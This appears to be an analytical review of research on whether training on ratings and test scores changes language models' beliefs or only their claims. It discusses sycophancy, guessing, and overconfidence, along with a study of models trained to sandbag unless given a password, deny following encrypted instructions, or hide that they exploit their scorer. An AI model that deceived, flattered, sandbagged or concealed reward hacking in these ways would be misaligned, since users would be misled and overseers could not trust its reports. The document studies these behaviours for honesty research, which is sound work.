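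This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a plan would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is still there.

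If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the direct translator will match 980 labels and the human simulator will match all 1,000, so training will favour the simulator. If people make no mistakes, both reporters will match every label, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

The human simulator can mislead people even if the system has no false beliefs. The predictor has to represent the tampering to forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and it has to keep that knowledge to go on making accurate predictions. But training a chatbot on ratings alters the same parameters that store its knowledge, and may not reward it for keeping what raters don't ask about or don't know.

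### Guessing on tests

Test scores can also reward a model for saying things it doesn't believe. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are graded this way.

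"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The expected score for answering with confidence *p* is then *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is above 0 only if *p* is above 0.75.

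Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model knows the answers to 60 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Guess the other 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 | −20 |

A model could have the same credences whether or not it guesses when unsure. It can write a date without believing it is right, just as a mouse can run from a rustle without believing there is a predator. Guessing on tests therefore fits the hypothesis that training changes answers but not beliefs.

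Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model can often do no better than guess. They show that learning to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses any language model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If half the statements are valid and half are random errors, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies these statements.

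The estimate is simpler for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

This theory covers the errors a model adds to its text, not those it copies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is just a statement that could appear in the documents. The newer version assumes the training text is valid. Neither version explains which beliefs a model will form from text that contains myths.

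The argument about scores requires only that training can make "I don't know" more or less likely after a given question. Training can do this because "I don't know" is a string of tokens, like any other answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model can't guess instead of abstaining, because it only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer. But the argument doesn't depend on the model making that choice.

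A better objection is that Kalai and colleagues offer two causes, lack of knowledge and rewards for guessing, without measuring how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and suggests comparing questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. A model has roughly the same lack of knowledge in both cases, but the honest answers differ.

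It is also unclear whether training on ratings makes models less truthful overall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on made-up answers as still debated. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions after such training. We expect this wherever raters' beliefs are more accurate than the average web page.

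### Overconfident answers

Further training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's answers were right about as often as the probabilities it assigned to them implied, but the match was worse afterwards.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found something similar in five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Further training made the gap between a model's top answer and the runner-up about two to twenty times as large, but accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets.

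This may show only that a model's output probabilities no longer express its credences, and not that training distorts the credences themselves. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that the answer is A and 0.3 that it is B. If it writes A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, but if it always writes A, it will be right 70 per cent of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of writing A towards 1, even if the model's credence stays at 0.7.

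Training on automatically checked answers has the same effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with known answers. The model got more problems right, but a measure of its overconfidence on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence after its answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, it does not train the stated confidence to be accurate, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration has to be a separate target of training. One way to train it is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in both cases subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 when it states 0.7 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when it states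 1.

Rewarding only the Brier score would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that training for both gave much better calibration on six tests, with no loss of accuracy.

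We can't tell from this success whether the accurate credences survived the earlier training. Calibration training shows a model which of its answers were right, so it could teach the model new credences instead of getting it to report the ones it already had.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when that is wrong. Many researchers blame raters for it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts. They also found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how this preference could pass from the ratings to a learned reward and then to the model.

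Tests of models at successive stages of training suggest that raters aren't the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. After learning to predict text, these models had learned to imitate example answers, and only then had training on preferences between pairs of answers. In one test, users described themselves and their beliefs and then asked for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or AI research. This table shows how often each model agreed with the user, where 50 per cent would be neutral:

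| Model | Text prediction only | After imitation | After preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across three tests and three models, training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from its final training on automatically checked answers. The same kind of training added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3, so the large increase may be specific to OLMo 3.

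Raters could still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues note that other chatbots, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers. Agreement on opinions is also weak evidence about accuracy, because a model can agree with a user about politics without holding a false belief.

Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy on factual questions. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question. Models did this even before further training, and a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. This could be reasonable, since professors are more often right.

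The second is giving way in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers. After further training, every model gave way more often than before. (Yang and colleagues found high rates of giving way even in models without further training, but their replies offered reasons and citations as well as objections.)

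A user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, but it should lower a model's confidence less when the model is already nearly certain. Suppose a user is four times as likely to object when an answer is wrong as when it is right. After an objection, a model with a credence of 0.6 in its answer should lower that credence to about 0.27 and conclude that the answer is probably wrong. A model with a credence of 0.99 should lower it only to about 0.96.

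When the user instead replied with a wrong answer, most of the further-trained models' confidence in their original answer had little effect on whether they switched. Several versions of OLMo-2 switched to the wrong answer on every question in the fifth where their original answer had the largest lead. Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of such questions. Yao and colleagues call the usual pattern compliance, because a response to evidence would have depended on how confident the model was.

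This favours the hypothesis that training changes only what models say. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured only the probabilities of the letters a model might write. A model could have lost its belief when the user objected, or the objection could have triggered a habit of agreeing regardless of what the model believes.

### Comparing claims with beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure belief and claim separately. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. In their experiment, a model acts as a shop assistant and a customer wants a product with a certain feature. The model's prompt may indicate that the cheapest product has the feature or lacks it, or may leave this out. These are the proportions of cases in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had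 the feature, before and after training to satisfy customers:

| Information in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability of the first token of its answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these estimates and the model's claims. A model scores 1 if its claims have no connection with its beliefs, and can score 0 if it claims exactly what it believes or exactly the opposite. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it.

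The last row of the table is strong evidence that the model made claims that conflicted with information it had, but weaker evidence about what it believed. A model that had learned to say "yes" to customers might never use the product information, and so might form no belief about the feature while selling. The belief estimates also come from the trained model's answers, and training can distort answer probabilities for the reasons given earlier.

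### Recovering the truth from models that say false things

If a model still has an accurate belief, it should be possible to get the truth out of it without teaching it the truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this at Anthropic in five settings. Two used an ordinary version of Claude, which gave false answers when a prompt pressured it to lie or implied that the user meant harm. The other three used specially trained models. One did mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password, another followed encrypted instructions but denied it, and the third concealed that it was trying to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers.

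The researchers then trained all the models on unrelated examples of honesty, in which a chatbot admitted to harmful instructions or to earlier lies. On average, the proportion of honest answers rose from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. None of the examples contained the facts that the models had misreported, so the models must already have known what they revealed.

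The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers quoted a model's statements back to it and asked whether they were true, it rated a false statement as more suspect than a true one about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure rose to 88 per cent when a model with honesty training did the judging. Both methods worked better than probes.

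The mathematics model is the hardest to interpret. It usually answers without the password, so its wrong answers may be the ones it believes, or it may have different beliefs in different contexts. Wang and colleagues think it generally knows that its wrong answers are wrong, partly because it called 77 per cent of its wrong solutions wrong when it wrote replies in the role of the user. But it also called 40 per cent of its correct solutions wrong. Their best method recovered only 58 per cent of the performance the model had with the password.

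This study shows that training can make a model say false things while leaving much of its knowledge intact. But most of the special training used imitation of dishonest or incorrect answers rather than ratings. The model that exploited its scoring system most resembles one trained to please raters, and after honesty training it gave honest answers only 36 per cent of the time.

The best evidence that further training can change beliefs is still that a model acted on a false baking temperature after training on synthetic documents. But all those documents treated the false temperature as correct, whereas most raters disagree with one another and see only what the model writes to them.

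### An experiment on ratings

Researchers could test the two hypotheses directly by starting with 200 facts that a model reliably uses, such as baking temperatures when it writes code for an oven. They could then train the model on ratings from simulated users. For 50 of the facts, every user would share the same mistake. For another 50, half the users would be mistaken, and their questions would reveal the mistake. All the users would be right about the other 100. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of training from users who were right about everything, to measure how much the model forgets for reasons other than the users' mistakes.

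Afterwards, the researchers could give both copies coding tasks that depended on the facts, with the results checked by a program rather than a user. They could also give both copies honesty training on unrelated subjects. If ratings change only answers, the first copy will tell mistaken users the wrong temperature but still write code that works, and honesty training will restore many of its correct answers. If ratings change beliefs, the first copy's code will use the wrong temperature too, and honesty training will make little difference.

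The result might differ between the two groups of mistaken facts. When only some users are mistaken, a model has to tell them apart from the others to please both, and keeping the correct temperature helps it do so. When every user makes the same mistake, the model can please them all by replacing the correct temperature with the wrong one.
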